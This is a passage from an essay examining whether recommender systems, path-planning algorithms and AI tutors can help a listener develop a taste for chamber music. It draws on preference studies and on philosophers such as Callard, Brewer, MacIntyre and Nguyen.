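For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) studied 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed these together and asked whether the user wanted to see more tweets like each one. Overall, users liked the engagement-based selection slightly better than the most recent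 tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations, but for political tweets they liked it less, by 0.18 standard deviations.

This gives Brown only partial support. Twitter's ranking seems to have served people's considered wishes about as well as a simple chronological list did, and worse on one kind of content. Milli and colleagues also made a third feed for each user from the ten tweets she had said she most wanted. It was less angry and less partisan than the engagement-based one. But this was almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the user's own. Hostility towards her opponents stayed about the same. People can endorse a desire to hear only from those who agree with them, and a recommender that serves endorsed desires will serve that one too. (The researchers had only about twenty tweets per user to choose from, so a platform with millions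 might do better.)

*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues, 2023) is the most direct test of the idea. The researchers first asked 898 people how much they actually wanted to read each of 52 news articles and how much they would ideally want to. An ideal preference is what someone says she would choose if she acted as she ideally wants to. The researchers then trained one set of models to predict actual preferences and another to predict ideal ones. In the main experiment, 6,488 new people said how likely they were to read or save 42 of the articles. Each then received one recommendation from the remaining ten, chosen by the actual-preference models, by the ideal-preference models or at random. Everyone had to read the recommended article.

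The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the two kinds of model would have picked different articles. All answers except the first are averages on a seven-point scale.

| Measure | Actual-preference pick | Ideal-preference pick |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off after reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
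| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

People were also willing to pay slightly more for the service that aimed at their ideals, $2.19 a month compared with $1.84. So there is a trade-off between what people enjoy and what they feel is good for them, and software can serve either. But each person read only one article and answered the questions right afterwards. Some may have said they were better off because that sort of article is supposed to make people better off. The models also used what people said about the other articles, not their clicks, so the experiment supports Brown's view that a recommender should ask users.

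Recent studies have used people's own feeds. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), a language model interviewed users about what they wanted to see and raised cases they hadn't thought of. Afterward, 48% of participants preferred the feed built from the interview, 29% preferred the alternative and 23% were neutral. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), 141 people saw two versions of their own Twitter feed and had to say which one contained more content reflecting a value they held. This experiment tested whether people notice when a feed is ranked by their values, but not whether such a feed is good for them.

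A long trial of ideal-preference recommendations on live feeds would be more informative, and it is clearly feasible. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) altered what people saw on Facebook, X and Reddit through a browser extension, which 9,386 people kept for at least a week. But it aimed to reduce political polarization, which was the researchers' goal and not necessarily the users'.

### Bill's ideal is a placeholder

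In the news experiment, the models of ideal preferences were more likely to recommend an article of personal finance tips, and the models of actual preferences one about a paternity scandal. Someone who would ideally read the finance article knows that she wants to manage her money better, and she can judge afterwards whether the tips were any good. A man who wants to exercise but keeps watching television already understands the value of being healthy. Both are engaged in self-cultivation. Bill says he wants to love chamber music, but he can't yet say what is good about it, so his stated ideal is mostly a placeholder for one he hopes to have later.

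Frankfurt's addict has two desires and needs to act on the right one, whereas Bill barely has the desire he endorses. This difference affects each part of the case. If we took away the guest's potato chips, she might be glad to eat the salad. But if the app removed every pop song, Bill would probably just listen to less music, because he has little desire to hear Haydn.

An engineer wouldn't learn much by asking Bill about his ideals either. If Bill had to rate from 0 to 100 how much he would ideally want to hear a given quartet, he might say 100 for all of them, because he can tell a great quartet from a dull one by a minor composer only by reputation. The participants in the news experiment could at least see from a post roughly what an article was about.

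He also can't supply the ratings that Anwar and colleagues need. If he sat through the whole quartet, he would find it dull and rate it perhaps 2. Its choice score is 3, so the formula gives an enrichment of (3 × 2 − 3) / 2 = 1.5, which is less than the pop song's. That low score is correct, because the quartet gives him very little at the moment. The 9 in the table is the rating he would give if he became the listener he hopes to be. The model can't represent his progress towards that, since a user's scores are fixed and nobody can play the same item twice.

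Better questions would not solve this problem. *You Know What You Will Like* (2026) reports that MovieLens users predicted how they would rate unseen films more accurately than recommenders did. Those ratings come mostly from films people chose to watch, so the result may not apply to music that someone normally avoids. But if Bill is just as good at predicting his reactions, he will correctly predict that tonight's quartet will bore him.

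We might ask users at a better moment. *So, Tell Me What Users Want, What They Really, Really Want!* (Lyngs, Binns and colleagues, 2018) is a comic dialogue in which a technology company's executives argue about what their product should maximise. One wants to interrupt people occasionally to ask whether they are doing what they most want to do. Bill, ten minutes into a slow movement, might well say no. Another wants to minimise regret, and Bill may regret a wasted evening. The company's ethicist proposes relying on the judgements of similar users with more experience. This would suit Bill best, because people who have learned to love quartets know things that he doesn't. But the recommender would then be following their preferences, and Bill's endorsement would only be his reason for trusting them.

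### How far a thin ideal can guide

Defenders of the view can reply, in a reconstruction of their argument, that even a thin ideal can guide a recommender. Bill can't explain what is good about chamber music, but he knows that he isn't looking for orchestral arrangements of pop hits or playlists of gentle strings for falling asleep. His request therefore rules out many recommendations that would improve his listening statistics without advancing his project. It also gives the app a reason to keep offering quartets even when he rarely clicks on them.

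Bill can also decide how hard to try. Khambatta and colleagues suggest letting people set how often an algorithm recommends a particular kind of content. Bill might ask for one piece of chamber music for every four pop songs. Bill, rather than the company, would then be deciding roughly how much say his later self should have over his evenings.

He is also not so different from other people who want to change. The lawyer in Brown's example wants to be a painter, but she has presumably not spent years painting and may have only a vague idea of what is good about it. Brown still thinks she should try her best. Even the man who wants to exercise may know little about what he will come to enjoy in it. Ideals can be more or less thin, and it would be odd if serving them were pointless below some level of detail.

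The most important part of the reply is that Bill can revise his ideal as he learns. He might begin by asking for chamber music in general. After a few weeks he notices that he likes it when the cello takes over the tune, so he tells the app, which finds more passages like that. Later he asks for pieces that are harder to follow. In the interview study, participants liked their new feeds best when their first descriptions had left out what was specific to them, which suggests that a vague request can be a good start.

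Those participants probably had their preferences all along, though, and needed help to put them into words. Bill has to acquire his preferences between interviews, so the method depends on whether he learns anything from listening. In the news experiment, among people who had declined the recommended article and then had to read it, those who got the ideal-preference pick said they were likelier to read similar articles in future, by 0.27 points on the seven-point scale. So people may come to like something they would ideally choose once they have tried it. People who had chosen to read their article showed no such effect. But the researchers hadn't predicted this contrast between the two groups, it was only borderline statistically significant, and nobody checked what the participants went on to read.

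Doing exactly what users ask is also risky. Brown worries that people with complete control over their feeds would miss recommendations that might lead them to question their desires. House, for example, was unlikely to ask for a "sapphic" playlist. Similarly, an app that played Bill only the composers he could name would teach him very little. To teach him more, it would have to interpret his request generously and include music he had never heard of.

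The reply shows that an app built on this view can offer Bill something that a recommender driven by clicks does not. It is weaker on what should happen when he revises his ideal, because he has to judge the change with the ear he has at the time. Suppose that after six months he tells the app that he only really wants slow movements, and a few months later that film soundtracks would do just as well. He may have found out what he likes, or he may have settled for what is easy. If the app accepts every revision, it could lead him back to roughly where he started, even though each request seemed reasonable. If it resists, it is relying on somebody else's idea of what he should listen to.

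## The case for guiding users step by step toward a new taste

An app can do everything Bill asks without guiding him toward a taste for chamber music. Some computer scientists think recommenders should help people's tastes develop. In *Recommender Systems for Self-Actualization* (2016), Bart Knijnenburg, Saadhika Sivakumar and Daricia Wilkinson argued for systems that "support users in developing, exploring, and understanding their own unique tastes and preferences" (quoted in Jannach, Said and colleagues, *Recommender Systems for Good (RS4Good)*, 2024). Self-actualization is the psychologist Abraham Maslow's term for becoming everything one is capable of being. The systems they proposed would help people get out of filter bubbles, where they see only more of what they already like, and would support their decisions instead of making decisions for them.

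Knijnenburg and colleagues suggested that, along with its best guesses, a system could list things it predicts a user will hate and things it can't make a prediction about. Bill would find quartets near the top of the predicted dislikes, and he could try to prove the prediction wrong. *Behaviorism is Not Enough* (Ekstrand and Willemsen, 2016) argues that a system that helps people change, for example to become fitter or more culturally aware, has to predict what they should choose in future, and that engineers can't infer this from what people choose now.

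An earlier proposal was just as ambitious but left the user much less to do. In *Faith in the Algorithm, Part 2*, Rodriguez and Watkins (2009) hoped recommenders would become "eudaemonic systems" (from the Greek word for a flourishing life), which would combine data about every part of a person's life to recommend jobs, friends, partners and books. The most ambitious version would meet her needs before she felt them, and she would trust that the algorithm had found what was best for her. "Thus, the perfect life is not an aspiration, but a well-computed path," they conclude. Such a system might get Bill to enjoy quartets, but on Callard's account the change would only have happened to him, because he never set out to make it.

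Later researchers have mostly followed the 2016 proposal in leaving the goal to the user. In *Reading News with a Purpose*, Sullivan, Bountouridis and colleagues applied this approach to news, with goals such as "Broaden Horizons". *Testing a Recommender System for Self-Actualization* outlined a plan to study a system that "supports user aspirations and exploration". Yu Liang and Martijn Willemsen went further and observed what listeners did over several weeks.

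### Choosing a genre and adjusting the mix

Liang and Willemsen built a tool to help people explore new music genres. Their first experiment, reported in *Personalized recommendations for music genre exploration*, compared three ways of picking tracks from a genre each participant had chosen. One of them ignored the participant's taste and used the genre's most representative tracks. A 2021 experiment added nudges, which steer people by how options are presented, without removing any. People tended to choose genres close to their own taste, but they chose more distant ones when those came first in the list. However, the experiment lasted only one session, and people judged playlists they hadn't yet listened to.

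Liang and Willemsen (2022), in *Exploring the longitudinal effects of nudging on users’ music genre exploration behavior*, therefore followed Spotify users for six weeks, paying them £1 for each of four sessions. At least 338 people completed the first two sessions, and 251 completed all four. In the first session, each person saw a list of 13 genres and picked one she was curious about and wanted to know better. The list began with the genres furthest from her taste, based on a comparison of the tags on her favourite artists with those on each genre's artists. Classical music was the most popular choice, so some participants were in roughly Bill's position.

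The tool then gave each track in the genre a score:

Score = w × match with the listener's taste + (1 − w) × match with typical tracks of the genre

This w is a setting in the tool, unrelated to the weight of Bill's later self. Both matches depend on four features of the sound: energy, danceability, acousticness and how positive the track sounds. Suppose a Strauss polka scores 0.7 for its match with Bill's pop songs and 0.4 for its match with typical classical tracks, while a Haydn slow movement scores 0.2 and 0.9. (All the numbers about Bill in this section are illustrative.) If w is 0.8, the polka scores 0.64 overall and the Haydn 0.34. If w is 0.2, the polka scores 0.46 and the Haydn 0.76.

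The first nudge was the starting playlist, for which the researchers randomly set w to 0.8 or 0.2. After listening for a week, people came back and set w themselves with a slider, and they did this again in the third and fourth sessions. A chart showed how the playlist compared with their own taste and with the genre. The second nudge, which only some people received, was to mark their previous playlists on the chart as well.

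Neither nudge had much lasting effect on how people used the tool. Those who started with the more representative playlist set the slider slightly further towards the genre in the second session, but the difference then faded. On average, people settled at about 0.6, and the marks on the chart didn't keep them near their earlier settings. They also listened less over time, and the share who said they had played a playlist at least twice fell from 86% for the first to 55% for the third.

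People who had chosen a distant genre found the representative starting playlist more helpful and satisfying than the personalised one. This is surprising if beginners need something familiar, but perhaps someone who asks for classical music wants to hear what it is normally like and would be a bit disappointed by a playlist of atypical pieces.

Liang and Willemsen also compared each person's most-played tracks on Spotify at the start and after six weeks. On average, these had shifted slightly toward the chosen genre, and the shift was larger for people who began with the representative playlist. Daily Spotify users changed less, presumably because the playlists made up a smaller part of their listening.

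Liang and Willemsen acknowledge that they can't tell whether the tool caused this change. Participants had agreed to play the playlists, so those plays may account for some of the change. Because the researchers measured closeness by the same four features of sound, someone who switched from dance music to quiet acoustic ballads could also seem to be moving towards classical music without playing any.

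### Planning a path to one piece

The slider lets Bill decide how far to go each week, but it doesn't plan ahead. Other researchers have designed algorithms that take a destination and look for a sequence of items leading to it. Zhu, Ge and colleagues (2022), in *Influential Recommender System*, present theirs as the first of its kind.

The algorithm takes a user's history, a target item and a maximum number of steps. It picks an item that suits the user's current taste but also brings her closer to the target, adds this item to her history as if she had accepted it, and repeats until it picks the target or runs out of steps. It learns from many people's histories which items tend to follow one another. In one example, a user had last watched the action film *Bulletproof*, and the target was the comedy *Mille bolle blu*. The path consisted of six more action films, then *Space Jam*, which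 is both an adventure film and a comedy, then three other comedies and finally the target. The model also estimates each user's "impressionability", meaning how readily she accepts outside influence, and chooses a more direct path for users who are more impressionable.

To measure how well a path works, Zhu and colleagues calculate the increase of interest:

Increase of interest = log Pr(user accepts target, given history and path) − log Pr(user accepts target, given history alone)

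They also count how many paths reach the target within 20 steps. Their system's paths did so for 14.2% of users in Last.fm music data and 25.9% in MovieLens film ratings, compared with 6.3% and 7.3% for the best alternatives.

These figures are easy to misread, because nobody actually followed the paths. Zhu and colleagues assume that the user accepts every recommendation, so a path "reaches" the target if the algorithm eventually recommends it. The probabilities come from a second recommender that stands in for the user, and it was a poor substitute on Last.fm. When the researchers tested it against what people had really played next, the right answer was among its top 20 guesses only 4.9% of the time. (Random guesses from the 2,682 items would have included it 0.7% of the time.)

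Newer systems plan the path differently. *Leveraging LLMs for Influence Path Planning in Proactive Recommendation* (2024) has a language model write it, with instructions to include the target, not to recommend it straight away, and to make neighbouring items closely related. Hou, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *ProRL*, use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out many paths and learns from the reward each one earns:

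Reward = α × increase of interest + β × increase of rank + γ × average acceptance

The increase of rank is how many places the target climbs in the simulated user's order of preference. Average acceptance is how likely she is to accept the items along the way, and α, β and γ are weights.

Under standard training, each extra item added a little to the reward on average, so the model learned to give everyone almost the same path of ten items, the maximum. Hou and colleagues fixed this by subtracting the average reward for a step, so that a longer path helped only if the extra items were better than average. On MovieLens, the paths then settled at about four items, and the increase of interest was 2.85, compared with 2.49 for the best earlier system. The new system also did best when the researchers switched to a different simulated user. But on data from the video game shop Steam, the switch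 cut its increase of interest from 1.12 to 0.20, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the simulation. Jannach and colleagues complain that researchers rarely test their algorithms on people, and that better scores on old data don't reliably lead to benefits in practice.

### From a film score to a late quartet

Suppose Bill's app plans a path to Beethoven's String Quartet in C-sharp minor, Op. 131, a late work in seven movements lasting about forty minutes. If the app recommended it today, Bill would have a 2% chance of playing it through. The app starts with film music instead. Each chance in the table assumes that he has played every earlier piece.

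| Step | Piece | Link with what came before | Chance he plays it | Chance he would then play Op. 131 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prelude from Bernard Herrmann's score for *Psycho* | He knows the film | 80% | 2% |
| 2 | Samuel Barber's *Adagio for Strings* | Also for string orchestra, and also used in films | 65% | 4% |
| 3 | Slow movement of Barber's String Quartet, Op. 11 | The same music in its original version for four players | 60% | 8% |
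| 4 | Cavatina from Beethoven's String Quartet, Op. 130 | Another slow movement for quartet | 45% | 16% |
| 5 | Beethoven's Op. 131 | Another late Beethoven quartet | 16% | |

This is a good path by the usual measures. The chance that Bill will play Op. 131 rises from 2% to 16%, so the increase of interest is the natural logarithm of 8, or about 2.08. The average acceptance of the four pieces leading up to it is 62.5%. But the chance that he plays all four and then Op. 131 is 0.8 × 0.65 × 0.6 × 0.45 × 0.16, or about 2.2%, which is hardly better than the 2% he started with. The increase of interest doesn't reflect this because it is calculated as if he had accepted every step.

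A better planner would change the path when Bill skipped a piece, a feature Zhu and colleagues list as future work. If he gave up on the Cavatina, the app might go back to Barber or try a lively Haydn finale. The path could do him good even if he never reached Op. 131. Step 3, for example, lets him compare two versions of the same music and hear how it sounds with only four players. A teacher might choose that step for this reason, whereas the algorithm would choose it because people who play one version often play the other. The algorithm orders pieces by what people tend to accept next, while a system based on levels of experience might order them by difficulty.

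### What happened when real listeners took small steps

Nonnemaker, Isufaj and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback-Driven Gradual Discovery for Expanding Musical Preferences*, tested a path planner on people. Participants each chose 20 songs they enjoyed and an unfamiliar genre they wanted to explore, then received six sets of 20 songs over up to two weeks. Six participants received songs in the new genre from the start. The other 15 moved towards it gradually, and for seven of them, the system also used their likes and dislikes to choose between possible paths.

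It did this by keeping two counts for each path, a for likes and b for dislikes, both starting at 1. The estimated chance that the listener would like the path's next song was a/(a + b), which was one half at first. A like added 1 to a for the path the song came from, and a smaller amount to a for each path with a similar song. If Bill liked the Barber, the estimate for its path would rise to 2/3, and the estimate for a path whose song had a similarity of 0.5 to it would rise to 1.5/2.5, or 0.6. The system favoured paths with high estimates but still tried some whose estimates were uncertain.

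By the end, people in the gradual groups rated their affinity for the new genre at 4.87 on a seven-point scale, compared with 1.94 for those who had gone straight to it. They also liked 34% of the songs they received from that genre, compared with 12% for the direct group. The direct group had reported more affinity at first but soon lost it. Using people's feedback seemed to help a little more, though the groups were too small to be sure.

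This is encouraging for Bill, but only 21 people finished the study, and some of them worked for the music video company that supplied the data. The direct group was also given as many as 120 songs in an unfamiliar genre within two weeks, which might discourage anyone.

The result also seems to conflict with Liang and Willemsen's finding that people exploring a distant genre preferred representative tracks. However, both of their starting playlists came entirely from the new genre, so the study didn't test whether starting outside that genre helps. Bill may do best to start with film music and then, once he reaches quartets, hear typical ones instead of those that sound most like pop.

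### Who chooses the destination

Nonnemaker and colleagues let people choose their own genre, but path planners don't require the user to choose the target. Zhu and colleagues expect businesses to use their planner to interest people in new or promoted items, although they picked targets at random in their tests. Hou and colleagues describe a "platform-specified target item", and their first example is a streaming service that has just acquired an exclusive jazz catalogue. According to *Proactive Guiding Strategy for Item-side Fairness in Interactive Recommendation* (2026), most earlier work doesn't clearly specify how researchers choose the targets. It selects targets to make recommendations fairer to the items, and those targets may or may not suit the user.

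The same algorithm could easily serve an advertiser. Suppose a record company pays Bill's app to promote an album of soothing strings for sleep. The first three steps could be the same as before, with some ambient music for strings as the fourth. If the chance that Bill will play the album rises from 5% to 40%, that is again an eightfold increase, so the increase of interest is again 2.08. The measure doesn't distinguish the two projects, and Bill couldn't tell them apart until the fourth step. The estimate of his impressionability could help the app avoid putting him off Beethoven, or help the record company find the listeners who are easiest to sell to.

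Nonnemaker and colleagues warn that a platform could use their method in this way, and they call for transparency and clear user control. (Whether the advertiser's path would manipulate Bill depends on more than who chose the target.)

If Bill sets the target himself, the advertiser has no influence over it, but Bill still can't tell whether Op. 131 is the right one. These planners also keep the same target throughout, whereas he might discover at step 3 that he wants to hear more Barber and leave Beethoven for another year.

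### Whether new listening means new valuing

Even if the path leads Bill to play late quartets every week, his plays alone don't show that he has the feelings or the reasons to act that Scheffler's account of valuing requires. He may be leaving on whatever the app recommends, or keeping a promise to researchers, as Liang and Willemsen's participants may have been.

Some experiments measure more than plays. Nonnemaker and colleagues asked about affinity, which is closer to feeling. Porcaro, Gómez and Castillo (2022) gave daily recommendations of electronic music for 12 weeks to 110 people who didn't particularly know or like it, and measured their attitudes as well as their behaviour. They found that diverse recommendations may make listeners more open to the genre. Openness is probably necessary for someone like Bill, but people are open to plenty of music that they never come to care about.

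Liang and Willemsen have some evidence about reasons to act. About three in ten people used the first playlist to look for other artists or songs in the genre. These people treated the genre as worth a little effort, which someone who only lets a playlist run may not do. But people who were coming to value a genre would probably explore it more as the weeks passed, and the participants explored slightly less, if anything.

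A change in what someone listens to is weak evidence of a change in what they value. The evidence would be stronger if the change lasted after the recommendations stopped, or if the listener gave something up for the music. If Bill gave up a free evening to hear Op. 131 in concert, without any prompting from the app, that would be better evidence than a month of plays.

Even a well-planned path determines only what Bill hears next, and he may not notice much in it. When he moves from Barber's *Adagio* to the original quartet movement, he might think it is the same piece with a thinner sound. *Let Me Introduce You* (2026) proposes adding introductions to songs on streaming services to encourage people to explore, much as a good radio presenter does. An introduction could direct Bill's attention to the cello this time, though it wouldn't show whether he had heard it.

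## The case that aspirants need teachers and companions

A teacher who wanted to know whether Bill had heard the cello would ask him. Several philosophers have described how people come to appreciate things like music, and in most of their accounts such exchanges matter at least as much as the choice of piece. If they are right, an ordered list of tracks is the wrong kind of help for Bill, however well a recommender chooses them. Most of these philosophers were not writing about software, so the claims below about recommenders are inferences from their accounts.

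### Parents, consumers and aspirants

Callard distinguishes three models of education. In the parental model, the student doesn't need to know what is good about the things she is learning, because her parents and teachers know it for her. She may work because she trusts them, has to attend or will get a treat. Callard thinks this model suits young children but is disrespectful to adults.

Callard objects to the consumer model of university education because students go to university largely to find out what is worth wanting. An ideal consumer knows what she wants before she shops, buys only that, and is satisfied when it matches what she had in mind. Students do shop for courses and review them afterwards, but on Callard's view they can't arrive with the knowledge a good consumer needs.

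On the aspirational model, the student knows she doesn't yet see the point of the subject and is working to see it. She looks for teachers because she can't do this alone. She wants them to tell her whether she is getting it right, and she hopes to stop needing them.

Most recommenders fit the consumer model, since they try to match items to what users want. The "eudaemonic systems" that Rodriguez and Watkins imagined fit the parental model, because they would compute a good life for each user. A path planner also fits the parental model if a company picks the target, though the company, unlike most parents, may not have the person's interests at heart.

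Callard's example of the third kind of help is the best teacher she ever had. This teacher stared at her intently while she spoke, and often replied only, "Another sentence." Callard would panic, thinking she had nothing left to say, and then find that she did. The teacher also stopped teaching a book once she knew it too well to be curious about what other people would say about it.

The teacher helped Callard without giving her any information. The teacher listened closely enough to tell that a thought was unfinished, asked for the rest just when Callard would have stopped, and left her to find it. Callard says she would not be the person she is without this teacher, but that the teacher did not make her that person.

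Suppose Bill tells such a teacher that a slow movement was sad. The teacher asks for another sentence, and Bill says the sadness is odd because the tune is cheerful. The teacher asks for one more, and Bill wonders whether the sadness comes from the cello, so he replays the movement to check. If he had typed "sad" into an app instead, it could have found him forty more sad slow movements. He might have enjoyed them, but he would have had no reason to listen to them differently.

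### Learning to listen by listening

Talbot Brewer's idea of a "dialectical activity" explains why Bill's second hearing matters. As the philosopher Tamar Schapiro describes it in her review of *The Retrieval of Ethics* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, this is an activity whose value nobody can see clearly at the outset. People begin with an obscure sense that something in it is good, and this sense becomes clearer as they take part. They then understand better how to take part properly, so they do it better and see more of its value. Brewer's examples include philosophy, conversation, friendship and the appreciation of art.

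On this view, Bill has to change how he listens, but a list changes only what he listens to. He might follow the tune of a Haydn movement in February, then follow the viola when he plays it again in May. These could be very different experiences, but a play count would record them the same way.

Brewer's view doesn't establish that Bill needs a teacher, because Bill could go through this process alone with a few good recordings. Other people matter more in Brewer's account of love and friendship, where each person treats the other's words and actions as signposts to what is worth being or doing. A list could give Bill the Cavatina, but not the example of a friend who loves quartets. He might see her stop talking when the music begins and wonder what she is hearing.

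Brewer treats a desire for philosophy as a response to its appeal, not as a desire to bring something about. Schapiro objects that people who love an ideal normally set themselves limited goals, such as writing a paper, at which they can succeed or fail. Her objection supports the case for the recommender, because Bill too can't just pursue better listening in general. He has to hear a particular piece on a particular evening, and a good list can supply such goals.

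Callard's chapter *Self-Creation and Responsibility* distinguishes aspiration from Brewer's dialectical activities because an aspirant moves from an inadequate grasp of a value to an adequate one. So Callard's student should eventually be able to manage without her teacher. Brewer thinks there is always more to understand, which suggests that even someone who has loved quartets for forty years could learn from a friend.

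### The child who plays chess for candy

Alasdair MacIntyre gives a stronger argument for needing other people. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Philosophy of Alasdair MacIntyre* retells his story of an adult who offers a child with no interest in chess candy for playing and more candy for winning. This gives the child a reason to win, and therefore to cheat if he can. But in time he may come to enjoy the particular combination of skills that chess demands, and cheating would then deprive him of what he plays for.

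MacIntyre calls the candy an external good because the child could get it in many other ways. The enjoyment of playing chess well is an internal good, which people can get only by playing. Jane also uses a reward, chocolate, to get through a symphony, but she promises it to herself and would refuse a bribe that defeated her purpose. The child has no such purpose yet, so an adult has to watch him for cheating.

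On MacIntyre's account, the child becomes a chess player by joining what he calls a practice, an activity with its own rules, internal goods and standards of excellence. Newcomers can't judge their own efforts, so they have to accept other people's standards at first. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a player relies on other players to explain strategies, assess his games, suggest improvements and give him opponents. They also have to be honest with him, since he won't learn much if everyone says he is playing well.

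Bill doesn't have to meet any such standard to use an ordered list. If he skips a quartet, the recommender treats it as a poor choice and adjusts the list to suit him. In a practice, Bill has to adjust. If he finds a Haydn finale shapeless, an experienced listener may tell him that he missed the return of the opening theme. Collaborative filtering does use other listeners' behaviour, but those listeners don't know Bill or expect anything of him.

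Listening to music may not be a practice in MacIntyre's sense. He counts chess but not tic-tac-toe, and farming but not planting turnips, and he leaves the boundary vague. Playing in a quartet surely qualifies, while putting on a record before bed may not. Many people also love music without having submitted to anyone's standards, although they probably picked some up from parents, friends and reviews. MacIntyre's argument is therefore more convincing for someone learning the viola than for Bill.

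Douglas Yacek, a philosopher of education, identifies four psychological components of aspiration. The aspirant glimpses a value he had missed or misunderstood, recognises that he falls short of it, accepts that he would have to change to live by it, and resolves to make it part of his life.

A list could give Bill the glimpse if the right piece came up at the right time. It would be less useful for showing him the distance, because it doesn't include anyone who is further along. He might notice the distance at a concert, if he starts to clap at one of Haydn's false endings while a friend just smiles. Companions can also help with the resolution, which is harder to abandon when friends have tickets too. But all four components are in the aspirant's own mind, so Yacek's account doesn't strictly require companions. A good memoir by a violinist might give Bill enough of an example.

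### When the streak takes over

An app can also make matters worse by giving Bill a standard of its own. In *Value Capture* (2024), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen tells of a relative who went on a long European holiday with two friends who wore Fitbits. The friends wouldn't go to the opera with her because it didn't involve enough steps. Nguyen doubts they ever decided that steps mattered more than art.

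Nguyen uses the term "value capture" for something that happens to people whose values are rich, subtle or still developing. Something in a person's surroundings, often an institution, presents a simplified version of her values, typically a number. That version then comes to dominate her reasoning in that part of her life, without her adapting it to her own circumstances. Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026) quotes an interview in which he says that "the simplified version takes over".

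People often choose value capture. They buy fitness trackers and use the language app Duolingo because points and levels keep them motivated. Nguyen doesn't think value capture is always wrong, but he thinks people overlook that they lose the chance to adjust their values to their own lives. When he took up rock climbing, he first tried to work his way up the standard difficulty scale and was miserable. He began to flourish when he looked for elegant climbs and tried to do them with as much control as he could.

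Suppose Bill's app shows him a streak of consecutive days on which he has played some chamber music. At first it gets him to listen on evenings when he otherwise wouldn't. By day 60 he is playing the same four-minute minuet just before midnight. When a friend invites him to hear Op. 131 in concert, he worries about fitting in the minuet, because the concert won't count. He would still say he wants to love chamber music. Nguyen calls this "application capture", in which someone describes a value as he always has but judges his success by the metric. A yearly total of minutes listened could have a similar effect, since it would reward Bill for leaving quartets on while he cooks.

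Nguyen contrasts value capture with the controlled use of a proxy. Someone might count steps for a few months, then ask whether he feels better and his body works better, and stop counting if the answer is no. Bill would find this harder. The walker already knows what it is like to feel well and can check the number against that. Bill's streak may be his clearest sign of progress, and he doesn't yet have the richer value he would need to check it against. Someone who has that value could tell him that sixty minuets at midnight are worth little. This seems the best argument for a teacher, and it holds whether or not listening is a practice.

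Teachers and schools can capture people's values too. Nguyen's main example is a magazine's ranking of American law schools. Applicants used to ask themselves what they wanted from a legal education, but after the ranking appeared, most seemed to want the highest-ranked school they could get into. A music teacher who graded Bill on how many composers he could identify might do him as much harm as a streak.

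Nguyen's example of good guidance is a friend who talked him into jazz by describing the thrill of watching live improvisation. He suspects she would have been disappointed if, ten years later, he had valued exactly what she valued in it. Still, he needed her view of jazz before he could develop his own. MacIntyre wants newcomers to submit to shared standards, but he also lets experienced members help revise them. Nguyen and MacIntyre therefore differ mainly about how far someone should eventually depart from what his teachers valued.

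### Recommending people, and talking to software

A defender of recommenders can reply that a music app could recommend a music appreciation class, a teacher, a listening group or an amateur quartet's open rehearsal, as well as tracks. Callard thinks universities work partly because they offer almost every subject, along with experts who will help anyone willing to make the effort. A streaming service already has the catalogue, and could direct people to the experts.

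This is a good reply, though it faces two obstacles. Few people with Bill's listening history will have clicked on an evening class, so the usual methods would rank it low. A company that measures success by time spent in the app would count his evening at the class as a loss. But these are faults in how companies score items, and they don't show that choosing items is the wrong kind of help.

The other reply is that software can now do some of the teaching. A large language model could ask Bill what he heard, point out something he missed and ask for another sentence. Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) explain in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* that developers can build a fluent tutor from a single prompt. They add that a model trained to be correct will usually give the full answer, whereas a good tutor often holds it back and asks a guiding question.

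Knowing when to ask is harder. Adak and colleagues examined 88 studies of conversational tutors. In 62, the tutor had an explicit teaching strategy, but in only 20 did it explicitly model the learner's current state. Only nine studies did both, based the teaching on the model and measured an outcome. Adak and colleagues conclude that AI tutors can improve learning, but that there is much less evidence on whether students can apply what they learn elsewhere or remember it later.

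Their survey also includes a five-month trial in a high school, where students used an AI tutor together with software that chose the order of their practice problems. Students whose order adapted to their progress did better in the final exam, which they took without any help, than those who had a fixed order. So choosing the next item well can be part of good teaching, which counts against dismissing lists altogether. However, Bill has no standard like an exam when he gets to the end of a quartet.

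Callard's teacher was also curious about what her students thought. A chatbot may only appear curious, but that might still be useful. In *Attentive Generative Artificial Intelligence Generates Learners' Interest*, by Takashima, Ohtake and Yamada, 36 university students read short articles about psychology. They shared their impressions with an AI that responded keenly or one that responded carelessly, or wrote them down alone. After talking to the keen AI, they liked the topic more and thought it more valuable. Bill would want both changes, but the researchers measured them straight after the conversation, so they may not last.

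### Whether the interest lasts

Researchers distinguish situational interest, which is temporary and depends on the situation, from individual interest, which develops over a long time. *Measuring Computer Science Enthusiasm* (2025) explains that situational interest can help individual interest develop, especially if it recurs, but that only long studies can detect individual interest. There is little evidence that conversational systems produce individual interest, and almost none of that evidence concerns listening to music.

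The closest experiment to Bill's case is about poetry. Zhi, Long and colleagues (2026), in *What Does AI Do for Cultural Interpretation?*, asked 400 American adults to read three poems, including Langston Hughes's "Theme for English B". For each poem, participants picked out three features of its style and explained their effect. Some worked alone, some saw one AI interpretation, and some had access to three.

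Trained graders scored the quality of the explanations from 1 to 5. People who saw one interpretation scored 0.87 points higher than those who worked alone, and those with access to three scored 0.59 points higher. Only the single interpretation increased enjoyment, multiplying the odds of a higher rating by about 2.6. This benefit appeared only among people who had never taken a university humanities course.

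This is encouraging, but people could see the AI's answers while writing their own, so they may have borrowed some of the better explanations. People who said they had used the AI, or whose wording was close to the AI's, scored higher but enjoyed the poems less. Relying on the AI may have spoiled their pleasure, or bored people may have relied on it more. The AI also didn't question or correct anyone, and the session took only about an hour.

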